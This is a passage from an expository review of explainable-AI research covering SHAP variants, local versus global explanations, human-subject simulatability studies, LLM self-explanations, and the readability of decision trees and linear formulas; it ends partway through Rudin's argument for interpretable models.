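*Baseline* SHAP fills in the absent features from one fixed reference case. The result depends heavily on the reference, and zero is often an arbitrary choice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model uses sex as a feature and the reference case is all zeros. For a man's prediction, SHAP gives being male a value of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model's predictions are the same.

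Most versions average over many cases from the data instead of using a single reference. *Marginal* SHAP draws values for the absent features from all cases, while *conditional* SHAP draws them only from cases that match the known features. The two versions agree when the features are independent, as area and waterfront are above, but can differ a lot when features are correlated.

Suppose the housing data also include the size of the house above ground, which always equals the area and which the formula ignores. For the 200 m² inland house, marginal SHAP gives +100 to area and 0 to the size above ground. Conditional SHAP gives +50 to each, because either feature reveals the other. Whichever we learn first gets the whole 100, and each comes first in half of the orders. So the "most important feature" of a prediction can depend on which version of SHAP a researcher uses.

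In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found this effect in a linear model of diabetes trained on data from 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional SHAP gave credit to all seven. This could mislead someone checking whether a model uses a protected feature such as sex. The conditional version is also hard to compute, because few cases match exactly on several features. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, a direct calculation gives every feature the same credit.

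Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many versions of Shapley values make Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof meaningless. The proof holds for any one way of assigning values to sets of features, but it doesn't show which way to choose, and that choice can matter more than the formula.

Marginal SHAP has a different weakness. It fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, so it may give the model a house with 60 m² of living area and 300 m² above ground. The training data contains no such house, so the model's output for it may be meaningless, but that output still affects the explanation.

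In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so a feature the model ignores should get no credit. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares more about the world than about the model, and may want a correlated gene to share the credit even if the model ignores it.

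They tested both cases. For the loans, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. For the genes, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

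The loan test was almost bound to favor marginal SHAP, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average. The test shows that marginal SHAP describes the model, but real applicants cannot set their age or past debts to the average. The gene result also depended on the model. When Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal SHAP did better too.

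*Causal* versions of SHAP take account of which features influence which others, but they need a diagram of causes and effects, which is seldom available. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that the marginal, conditional and causal versions give different results for the same linear model. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) list seven ways to represent an absent feature, and none of the eight versions they tested made fraud analysts more accurate.

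Most people use marginal SHAP, mainly because it is much easier to estimate. It also suits tests of whether people understand a model, because it gives a value of zero to any feature the model ignores.

### What one explanation reveals about the model

People often want to use a SHAP explanation for more than the prediction it describes, for example to work out what the model would predict if the house were 10 m² larger. Whether this works depends on what else they know about the model.

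Suppose they know that the model is linear and that they know the averages. The waterfront house is 10 m² larger than average and area has a SHAP value of +20, so the weight of area must be 20 / 10 = 2. The waterfront value is 0.99 above its average and has a SHAP value of +198, so its weight must be 198 / 0.99 = 200. With the average prediction, they can then write down the model's whole formula after seeing only one local explanation.

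If they know only that the model is a large forest, they can conclude much less. The forest might treat a house of 170 m² quite differently from one of 160 m², and the +20 would not rule this out.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines this idea precisely. The definition starts with the set of models that a person considers possible, such as all linear formulas or all trees with at most three levels. The person sees a prediction and keeps only the models that would have made it. They then see the explanation and keep only the models that would also have produced that explanation.

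An explanation counts as *informative* if this last step makes the remaining set less flexible. Günther and colleagues measure flexibility by how well the models in the set could fit randomly labeled data. If an explanation rules out a few models but the rest could still fit almost any pattern, the person has learned nothing useful about the model's other predictions.

By this definition, SHAP is informative about trees with a fixed maximum depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. The proof uses the fact that the marginal SHAP values for a house depend only on the model's average prediction and its outputs for houses that share at least one feature value with that house. A deep enough tree can isolate those houses in tiny branches and predict anything for the rest. SHAP is also not informative about forests of unlimited size, because a forest is equivalent to one very deep tree.

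The result also covers additive models, which predict by adding up one curve per feature. If the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, SHAP gives the height of each curve at one point, relative to its average, but no information about the points next to it. This is an argument for interpretable models, because someone who can see the curves doesn't need to infer them from single points.

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of complex models give no tangible information about the model unless the developer supplies something more, such as a guarantee that the explanation stays similar for nearby cases. They proved that this guarantee makes explanations informative if they report how fast the output changes with each feature.

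Their proofs are sound but concern the worst case. A forest trained on real house prices is unlikely to change wildly between 160 and 170 m², and a person who assumes this has already ruled out some models. The theory does show that the person's conclusions depend partly on this assumption, and the SHAP diagram will not reveal whether it is wrong. The definition also describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience, so an explanation that is informative in theory may still be useless to people.

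### Which kind helps people more

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) compared local and global explanations by asking 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a neural network would label each of 40 images "zebra". The explanations used concepts such as "striped", "horse shape" and "savannah" instead of single pixels. A local score estimated how much a concept had contributed to the network's output for one image, and a global score was the average over many pictures of zebras.

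All participants received basic facts about the network and a few examples of its predictions. One group of 27 got no further explanation and predicted the output correctly 69% of the time. A second group of 28 also saw the global scores and got 65%. A third group of 23 saw both the global scores and the local scores for each image, and got 82%.

Local scores clearly helped on this task, but no group saw them alone, so it is unclear whether the global scores contributed to the 82%. Some members of the third group said they had used the global scores to decide how much weight to give each local one. The local scores may also have given away the answer, because people saw them for the same images they had to judge. For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, for example, all the local scores were zero and the network's answer was "not zebra".

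The gain was larger on images that the network classified correctly, where accuracy was 66% with no explanation and 84% with both kinds. On the 11 images it got wrong, accuracy was 68% with no explanation and 74% with both, a difference that could be chance. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task favors local explanations, because it asks about single images and many were unusual.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) removed the explanations during the test. Their 173 participants worked with models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. One was logistic regression, an interpretable model that gives each word a weight, and the other was BERT, a large neural network for text. Both models classified almost 90% of reviews correctly, while people manage only about 60%, so participants could not do well just by guessing the truth, as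 the teachers in Bell and colleagues' survey may have done.

Participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or change its answer, without changing the guest's opinion of the hotel. In the training rounds, they saw the model's new output after each edit, and most groups also saw highlights on the words that influenced the output. A test review with no highlights followed every two training reviews.

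For BERT, two groups saw highlights from the popular local methods LIME and integrated gradients. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behavior around one review, and integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word between a reference input and the actual review. For two other groups, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT. It matched BERT's answer on 88% of a large set of new reviews. One of these groups saw highlights based on the linear model's weights, and the other saw those highlights and a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class.

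| Explanation of BERT during training | Test reviews for which people changed BERT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| LIME highlights | 8% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 14% |
| Highlights from the linear imitation | 21% |
| Highlights from the linear imitation and word list | 32% |

Only the last group did significantly better than the group with no explanation. Integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were visible, but not in the test. The last group could remember words from its list, and about 18% of its insertions in the test contained one.

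This is good evidence that global information carries over to new cases better than local highlights. But the list was an extra aid, and no group saw a similar list built from LIME or integrated gradients. Part of the advantage may come from having a short list of words to learn, whatever method produced it. The linear imitation's highlights may also have been easier to learn from because each word had the same weight in every review, while a local method can score the same word differently from one review to the next.

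Seeing the interpretable model's weights as highlights helped people little in this experiment's test. Those who had seen them guessed the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had not. They could change its answer far more often during training (37% of reviews against 8%), but hardly more often in the test (16% against 15%). They also lowered its confidence by about three points more in the test. Arora and colleagues call this gain significant, but the margin of error in their table includes zero. No explanation of either model significantly improved people's guesses about its output. Knowing a few words that push the model one way seems to be enough to manipulate it, but not to predict its output, which depends on how all the words in a review add up.

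Both experiments tested explanations of black boxes, or compared a black box with an interpretable model. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared local and global explanations of decision trees, which people can in principle read without help. The trees predicted whether a patient would develop heart disease. The local explanation stated in words the rule that applied to the patient. The global explanation listed every rule that led to a high-risk prediction, then named the one that applied.

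The 49 participants marked which features they thought the model used. For a simple tree, they got 7% of the features wrong with the local explanation and 19% with the global one. For a harder tree, they got 13% and 30% wrong. Yet they rated the two explanations about equally complete and understandable, and most preferred the global one. Only 11 people were in a group that clearly favored local explanations.

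The difference in errors partly reflects the scoring. The right answer was the features in one rule after a local explanation, but every feature in the tree after a global one, so people who read the global explanation had more to find and remember. If they marked only the features in the patient's own rule, they would have lost points for a sensible answer. The trees and patients also differed between conditions. No one had to predict the outcome for a new patient, the task for which a list of all the rules should be most useful.

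Other studies found the opposite preference. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) preferred local explanations. In an early test for *Incremental XAI* (2024), most of the 14 participants preferred explanations that changed with the case to a fixed global one, though some of the changing explanations covered groups of cases rather than single ones. In the same study, local explanations matched the model's outputs more closely than global ones. This is an advantage, since one simple description of a complex model has to be wrong about some cases. But participants in Sivaprasad and colleagues' study made more errors with the explanations they preferred, so preference is a poor way to choose between local and global explanations.

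The results are more consistent when grouped by task. Local explanations worked best when people judged the same case that the explanation described, especially if it was unusual, while global explanations worked best when people dealt with new cases on their own. A homeowner who disputes the valuation of one waterfront house needs a local explanation, and a tax assessor who wants to know how the model will treat next month's houses needs a global one.

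Adding global explanations to local ones may also help mainly when people cannot check a prediction for themselves, whether the data is text or a table. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the addition helped in studies where people judged predictions from tabular data, such as the risk that an offender will commit another crime. In studies where people could read a text and see whether the explanation made sense, the global explanations only added work. Arora and colleagues also used text, but people could not tell which reviews were fake by reading them, and the global word list helped.

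## Do added explanations help people predict a model's output?

Researchers test whether an explanation helps by keeping the model fixed, adding the explanation and measuring how much better people predict the model's output. The result depends heavily on what people can see while they predict. In the zebra experiment, people predicted a network's output better when they saw local scores for the image they were judging, but those scores may have revealed the answer. Many tests of explanations have this problem.

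### When the explanation contains the answer

Because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, anyone who sees them along with the average can work out the model's output. For the 160 m² waterfront house, the sum is 602 + 20 + 198 = 820, which requires no knowledge of houses or the model. When the output is a class, people can often predict it by checking which way the bars point overall.

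Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output. Some of the students saw bars showing the evidence for and against each class, and all of these students settled on roughly adding up the bars or going by the longest.

Explanations can also help a computer program predict a model's output. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained programs to stand in for the participants in a study. After 16 examples, a program that received the LIME explanation of each new case predicted the model's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% without explanations. After 100 examples, accuracy was 100% with explanations and 86% without.

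Researchers ask people to predict a model's output because a correct prediction should show understanding, but it doesn't when people can read the output off the display. This is a flaw in the test rather than in SHAP or LIME, since in real use the output normally appears next to the explanation and nobody has to predict it. Bell and colleagues showed participants a SHAP diagram for the same house they were judging, which may explain some of SHAP's good result in housing.

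The main remedy is to explain some cases and test people on others, as Hase and Bansal did. They counted three earlier studies that had used the same cases for both. Researchers also need to know how well people would have done without the explanation, because otherwise a good score doesn't show that the explanation helped.

*Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) lacks this baseline, so its results can't show whether the explanations helped people predict the model's output. In the study, 44 people judged whether forecasts from a Dutch retailer's sales model would be badly wrong. The explanation listed the five most important features, each with its value and the range in which the model's forecasts are reasonable. People answered 84% of these questions correctly, and 75% of the questions about how to change the features to get a reasonable forecast.

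A control group of 31 people saw no explanations, but Lucic and colleagues did not ask them the same questions, because early testers had found the questions confusing without an explanation. The study therefore can't show how much the explanations helped. The explanations may also have given away much of the answer, since a row of values outside their ranges is a strong hint that the forecast is wrong.

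Researchers should balance the model's right and wrong outputs, as described earlier, and require participants to answer every case. Some explanations cover very few cases, and if participants could skip the rest, a narrow explanation would look better than it is.

### A controlled test of five methods

Hase and Bansal were the first to combine all four remedies. They collected more than 2,100 answers from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks. Some networks classified short movie reviews as positive or negative, and others used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

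The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five features with their estimated weights.
- Anchor gave a rule under which the model almost always produces the same output.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that ended with a different output.
- Prototype showed the most similar example that the network had learned. (This method needs its own kind of network, which classifies new cases by their similarity to such examples.)
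- Composite combined the other four.

For forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted the outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again, without seeing explanations for them. For counterfactual simulation, they saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. This explanation does not reveal the answer, because it describes an output the student can already see.

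Before seeing any explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on text and 71% on tabular data. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost after seeing them. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
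|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two changes in bold are significant. LIME helped with tabular data (p = 0.014), and Prototype helped with counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). Showing four explanations together did not clearly help with anything.

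Even the two positive results are fairly weak evidence. The table contains 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one to be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The study was also small. Students took 39 tests in all, about four for each combination of method and data, and that total includes second tests that ten students took with a new method and new data. The margins of error run from about 8 to 13 points either way, so LIME's true gain on tabular data could be from 2 to 20 points. Most of the other methods could have helped by 10 points without the study detecting it.

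Some of the improvement that Hase and Bansal attribute entirely to the explanations could come from practice, because students saw the same examples and test cases twice and no group repeated the test without explanations. Practice cannot have helped much in forward simulation, though, where three of the five scores fell.

Four of the five methods did better in counterfactual than in forward simulation, and LIME did about equally well in both. The difference may be due to memory, because students in the forward test had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, and some said this was hard. In the counterfactual test, they had the explanation in front of them.

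Even when an explanation is on the screen, it has to address the change made to the input to be useful. In one item, the model had rated a review as positive because it mentioned a funny moment, although the reviewer thought the film "pretty much sucks". The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME's list showed that "funny" and "moment" outweighed the negative word, which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. After seeing LIME or Prototype explanations, people got five of six answers right, up from three.

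In another item, the altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model's output flipped to negative. The Anchor explanation was that reviews with the word "bittersweet" are almost always positive. This doesn't help people predict the output when the word is removed, because a condition can be enough to produce an output without being necessary for it, and counterfactual questions often depend on what is necessary. After seeing the explanations, students got only seven of 13 answers to this item right.

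Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings, but a higher rating did not predict a more accurate answer. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was similar. A small link is therefore possible, but a developer could not identify the most useful explanation by asking people which is clearest.

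### Larger tests with reviews and house prices

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas, 2023) repeated the forward test with 241 students and staff at a Spanish university. The model checked whether Amazon reviews for chocolate bars were about the product. Participants studied 20 reviews, predicted the model's output for ten others, studied the first 20 again with explanations, and predicted the same ten again.

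One group saw the five words that SHAP rated most influential. Another saw which words in the review were typical of reviews of the product. The last group read explanations by GPT-3, a language model that wrote a plausible reason for each output without access to the model being explained.

| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| Typical words | 76.2% | 72.8% |
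| GPT-3 | 69.7% | 70.1% |

This result is more precise than Hase and Bansal's. A rough calculation from the published spread of the scores puts SHAP's effect between a loss of 3.4 points and a gain of 2.4, so it probably did not help much with these ten reviews. Scores in the group that saw typical words fell by slightly more than chance would usually produce.

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suggest that people started with high scores because anyone can tell whether a review is about chocolate bars. High starting scores cannot fully explain the result, since people were still wrong more than a quarter of the time and had room to improve. Hase and Bansal's students started at about the same level with tabular data and improved with LIME. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also suggest that some participants judged the reviews by their own standards, despite repeated reminders to predict the model's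 output, in which case an explanation of the model would not have helped them. The test balanced relevant and irrelevant reviews but not the model's right and wrong outputs, so using common sense was a reasonable strategy.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of explanation, the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes how a case would have to change for the model to give a different output. In their study, the explanations described changes to a house that would lower its predicted price by €50,000. A point explanation gives one altered house with exact values, such as a living area of 112 m². An interval explanation gives a range for each feature, such as 105 to 115 m², which might give people a broader idea of how the model behaves.

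The 236 participants worked with a random forest that predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. Each saw SHAP scores, point explanations, interval explanations or no explanation. In the first 20 rounds, they also saw the model's prediction and had to estimate the true price. Only the interval group came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations.

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of explanation they tested. On their standardized scale, the average error was 0.164 lower with intervals than with no explanation, 0.123 lower with points and 0.097 lower with SHAP. Only the reduction with intervals was statistically significant, but the three reductions are close together. These results do not support their conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior.

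The researchers also count the more accurate estimates as better understanding of the model. But participants could see the model's prediction and could have done well by copying it. In the last part of the study, participants chose whether they or the model would make the estimate for each of 30 houses. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Perhaps interval explanations also made people stay closer to the model's price in the first part, which would have improved their estimates without improving their understanding.

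The middle part of the study was a proper test of prediction, because participants guessed the model's output for 20 new houses and saw the actual output, with an explanation, only after each guess. None of the explanations led to significantly better guesses. One reason may be that the counterfactual explanations described how to make a house €50,000 cheaper. This is useful to someone who already knows the predicted price, but it gives little idea of what price the model will predict for another house.

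### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can explain its own answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations still help people predict what the model will answer. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an altered question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car.

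The 28 participants predicted the model's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without the explanation and 63.4% with it. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth say the explanations consistently helped people, which overstates a gain of two percentage points. The effect ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six, depending on how the researchers had altered the question.

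Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a general criterion that also applied to the second question, but not when the second question changed a condition they had not covered. Sometimes an explanation misled participants because it included a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

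Hong and Roth gave the same task to two AI judges, and the explanations raised their accuracy far more than the human participants', by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. Some of this gain may come from the scoring. The judges first decided whether they had enough information to infer an answer, so an explanation could raise their scores by making them more willing to guess. The AI judges' predictions also matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

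Much of the newer research uses AI predictors in place of people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers raised other models' prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five AI predictors and found no gain from ordinary explanations. Explanations from specially trained models helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

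According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), AI predictors can also bypass an explanation by working out the answer themselves. Their predictions then provide no evidence about the explanation. These studies help show what the explanations contain, but Hong and Roth's results are a reason not to assume that people would gain as much from them as AI predictors do.

### When people do learn from explanations

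The clearest recent gains come from the main experiment in *CoAX*. In it, 335 people used five features to predict a model's output for wines, forest plots or people's incomes. One group saw no explanations, another saw bars showing how important each feature was, and a third saw bars that also showed which class each feature supported. In each of two sessions, participants practiced on ten cases and learned the right answer after each one. They then took two tests of 18 cases, one with the bars and one without.

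The test without bars is more informative because people cannot read the answer from them. People who had practiced with either kind of explanation did significantly better on it than people who had never seen one, though the exact pattern varied across the three datasets. They had learned something they could use on new cases. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted models of different strategies to the answers, between a third and two-thirds of those who had practiced with the two-sided bars still seemed to be adding up the features' effects from memory. The others, like the people who had seen no explanations, seemed to rely on a few features they considered important in general.

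There are some reasons for caution. The group without explanations was small, about 16 people per dataset. The other groups predicted each practice case twice, once without the bars and once with them, so they spent more time on each one. Some also took the test with bars before the test without them. Since the bars nearly give the answer away, the first test may have given them 18 more solved examples. The researchers also excluded 165 people who failed a check of whether they understood the display, so the gains may not apply to everyone.

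Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used an explanation that did not give the answer away. They showed 200 people a jagged curve and asked which of two classes an AI would assign it to. The answer depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. The explanation highlighted this stretch but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley, so people had to work out the rule and apply it. Without the highlighting, the stretch was hard to find among the curve's random peaks and valleys.

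Baer and colleagues also varied how accurate the explanation was, by moving the highlighting partly off the right stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people took a test of 20 new ones:

| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so people learned little from explanations that were 70% accurate. The difference between 85% and 100% could be due to chance. Even with perfect explanations, people fell into two groups, with some predicting very well and others hardly better than chance. The curves and the AI were artificial, so we can't use these percentages to set a required accuracy for SHAP, but they show that a partly wrong explanation can lose most of its value.

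One difference that may account for many of the gains and null results is whether people can rely on what they already know. Explanations added little to people's predictions when the models dealt with familiar things such as chocolate bars, house prices and cheetahs. They helped more when people had little knowledge to draw on, as with a random curve or the effect of acidity on a wine's rating. They also helped with incomes, which are more familiar, but Hase and Bansal had balanced their cases so that people could not predict the model's output by guessing the true answer.

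The other difference is whether what people learn from one case applies to the next. Every row of a table has the same few features, so someone who learns that more education raises the predicted income can use this for the next person. Two movie reviews may share few words. This could be why LIME helped Hase and Bansal's students with tabular data but not with text. Röber and colleagues also used a table and found no gain, but their participants could draw on their own ideas about house prices. No experiment has varied both factors while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains a guess.

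People also have to remember an explanation, and some are easier to remember than others. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, explained a neural network to 340 people with a simple set of weights, a small decision tree or both. People found the tree harder to recall than to read, and their predictions were worse when they could not see it. This was not true of the weights. Everyone saw an explanation, so the study does not show how much either kind helped compared with having none.

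Finally, the explanation has to contain the information people need to make the prediction. Chen, Johnson and colleagues asked 80 people whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. People who saw LIME's weights were right 69% of the time, compared with 49% for those without an explanation and 41% for those with SHAP. LIME estimates how the output changes near the case being explained, so the sign of a feature's weight indicates whether the output would rise.

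A SHAP value compares the case with the average. In the housing formula from the previous section, a house of 140 m² gets a SHAP value of −20 for its area because it is smaller than average, even though a larger area would raise its price. Someone who takes the minus sign to mean that area lowers the price will wrongly predict that the same house would be priced lower if it were larger.

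## How people read trees and formulas, and what SHAP can get wrong

With an interpretable model, people can look at the rule itself instead of interpreting SHAP values. The best case for using one is that people can follow the model's steps, that those steps are exactly what produces the prediction, and that the model is about as accurate as a black box. Experiments with people mainly test whether they can follow the steps.

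### Following a path and adding up a score

The pupil with one past failure, 20 days absent and two hours of study a week gets a "fail" from the school's decision tree. A reader reaches that result by answering yes to both questions (a past failure, more than ten days absent), without doing any arithmetic or looking at the study time.

The school's formula (0.3 × past failures + 0.02 × days absent − 0.05 × hours of study) takes more work. The reader has to multiply three times, add up the results and compare the total of 0.6 with the cut-off of 0.5.

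Suppose the pupil's parents ask what would change the prediction. According to the tree, the pupil needs ten fewer absences, and more study would make no difference. According to the formula, the score is 0.1 too high, so either five fewer absences or two more hours of study would be enough. The tree's answer is quicker to find because the formula requires a division, but the formula gives more options and shows how close the pupil is to passing.

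The formula is better for questions about the whole school, because each day of absence adds 0.02 to every pupil's score. In the tree, absences count only for pupils who have failed a class and missed more than ten days. A bigger tree might test absences in a dozen places with different limits, and the reader would have to find them all. Neither display directly shows which feature matters most overall, though a tree's layout draws attention to the feature at the root, which many of Bell and colleagues' participants picked.

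A large tree can be easy to apply but hard to grasp as a whole. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 end nodes, but a reader needs at most ten tests for any one pupil. A long formula is easy to scan but tedious to apply, since one with 33 features fits on a page but takes 33 multiplications per pupil.

### Which displays people read best

The layout can matter even when the rule stays the same. Anyone could rewrite the school's tree as a *decision table*, which lists the combinations of conditions with their outputs:

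| Failed a class before? | More than ten days absent? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pass |
| No | Yes | Pass |
| Yes | No | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | Fail |

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables with trees, plain if-then rules, and rules whose conditions use weighted sums of features. People solved problems more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and voted them easiest to use. A table, a tree and a set of plain rules can all express the same model, so how well people understand a model also depends on its format. But a full table doubles in length with each added yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions need 1,024 rows.

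In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had each of 1,000 people recruited through Prolific carry out the calculations of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. They analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. The data were artificial and the features had names like "a" and "b", so nobody could guess the output from experience.

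People saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they got worksheets with a blank for every multiplication and sum, with a page for each layer of the network. After working out the output for one input, people had to say what the output would be if one feature changed slightly. Slack and colleagues balanced the cases so that someone guessing would get each task right 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time.

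| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The tree clearly beat both other models. Logistic regression beat the network after the change and on both tasks together, but its four-point lead on the first input was not significant after the researchers corrected for running 28 tests. They analyzed the answers for each model as if they came from different people, but the same people answered for all three. A paired test like Bell and colleagues' would have been more suitable and might have detected a difference.

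The scores are low given that the models had at most five features. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed at random, about 54% worked it out for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. The worksheet may have made the logistic regression harder than necessary. Its last step was to turn the total *t* into a probability, 1 / (1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ), and check whether this was above 0.5, which is the same as checking whether *t* is above zero.

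Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. In one tree, an input that ended five levels down took 17 operations and one that ended ten levels down took 32. People took longer as the count rose, and with trees they made more mistakes. Some spent more than half an hour on a neural network.

These results support the claim that people can follow a small tree. They are weak evidence of how well people would do with an explained black box, because people who use a random forest at work don't count its votes by hand. Bell and colleagues' participants saw a ranking of features instead.

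But some people do need to run the model. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defense attorney who wants to check a client's risk score and to argue how it would change if the facts were slightly different. An attorney could do this with a short tree, but a ranking of features would not be enough to check the score.

### What medical students preferred

People's ratings of explainability don't follow the usual order, which ranks neural networks as the least explainable and linear regression as the most. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) asked medical students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well displays of five kinds of model explained a prediction. One hundred students saw models that predict heart disease from 13 features, and 101 saw models that detect tumors in brain scans. One of the five kinds was a support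 vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest margin it can find.

| Model | Heart disease: median rating | Heart disease: accuracy | Brain scans: median rating | Brain scans: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 74% | 4 | 58% |
| Random forest | 5 | 78% | 4 | 66% |
| Linear regression | 4 | 63% | 3 | 44% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 82% | 3 | 66% |
| Neural network | 2 | 84% | 2 | 89% |

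For heart disease, students' ratings of the tree and the forest did not differ significantly, nor did their ratings of the linear regression and the support vector machine. They liked the forest, a black box, about as much as the tree and more than the linear formula. In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had already found with four other datasets that perceived explainability does not fall steadily as performance rises.

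Much of this is due to what the students were shown. The forest had 100 trees, but students did not see all of them, and Herm and colleagues suspect that this raised its rating. The neural network came with no explanation, so its low rating shows only that students dislike getting no explanation. In a second experiment, 98 students rated the brain-scan network with various explanations. The median rating rose from 2 to 6 when they saw either the areas of the scan that had led to the output or similar scans for comparison. The tree's median rating on the same data was 4.

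Herm and colleagues measured only ratings. They assumed that students who liked an explanation would understand the model and perform better with it, but they did not test this. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between ratings and accurate predictions. The accuracy figures for linear regression are also suspicious. About 55% of the brain scans showed no tumor, so always answering "no tumor" would have been more accurate than the regression, which scored 44%. This suggests a problem with the setup rather than a weakness of linear models in general.

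In several of these comparisons, the tree and the formula differ more from each other than interpretable models differ from black boxes. Slack and colleagues' participants were 13 points better at working out the tree than the logistic regression. Bell and colleagues' housing participants were also better at predicting the tree's output than the formula's, but much better at naming the formula's most important feature. These results fit what each display makes easy. Because the two differ this much, an average over "interpretable models" depends heavily on which ones the researchers include.

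### Rudin's argument for exactness

None of these results answers the second claim, that an interpretable model shows its real reasons. Rudin argues for it roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behavior.
2. It cannot reproduce all of that behavior. If it did, people could simply use the explanation as the model and would not need the black box.
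3. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time.
4. People who do not know which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, and so cannot trust the black box.
5. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the two cannot disagree.

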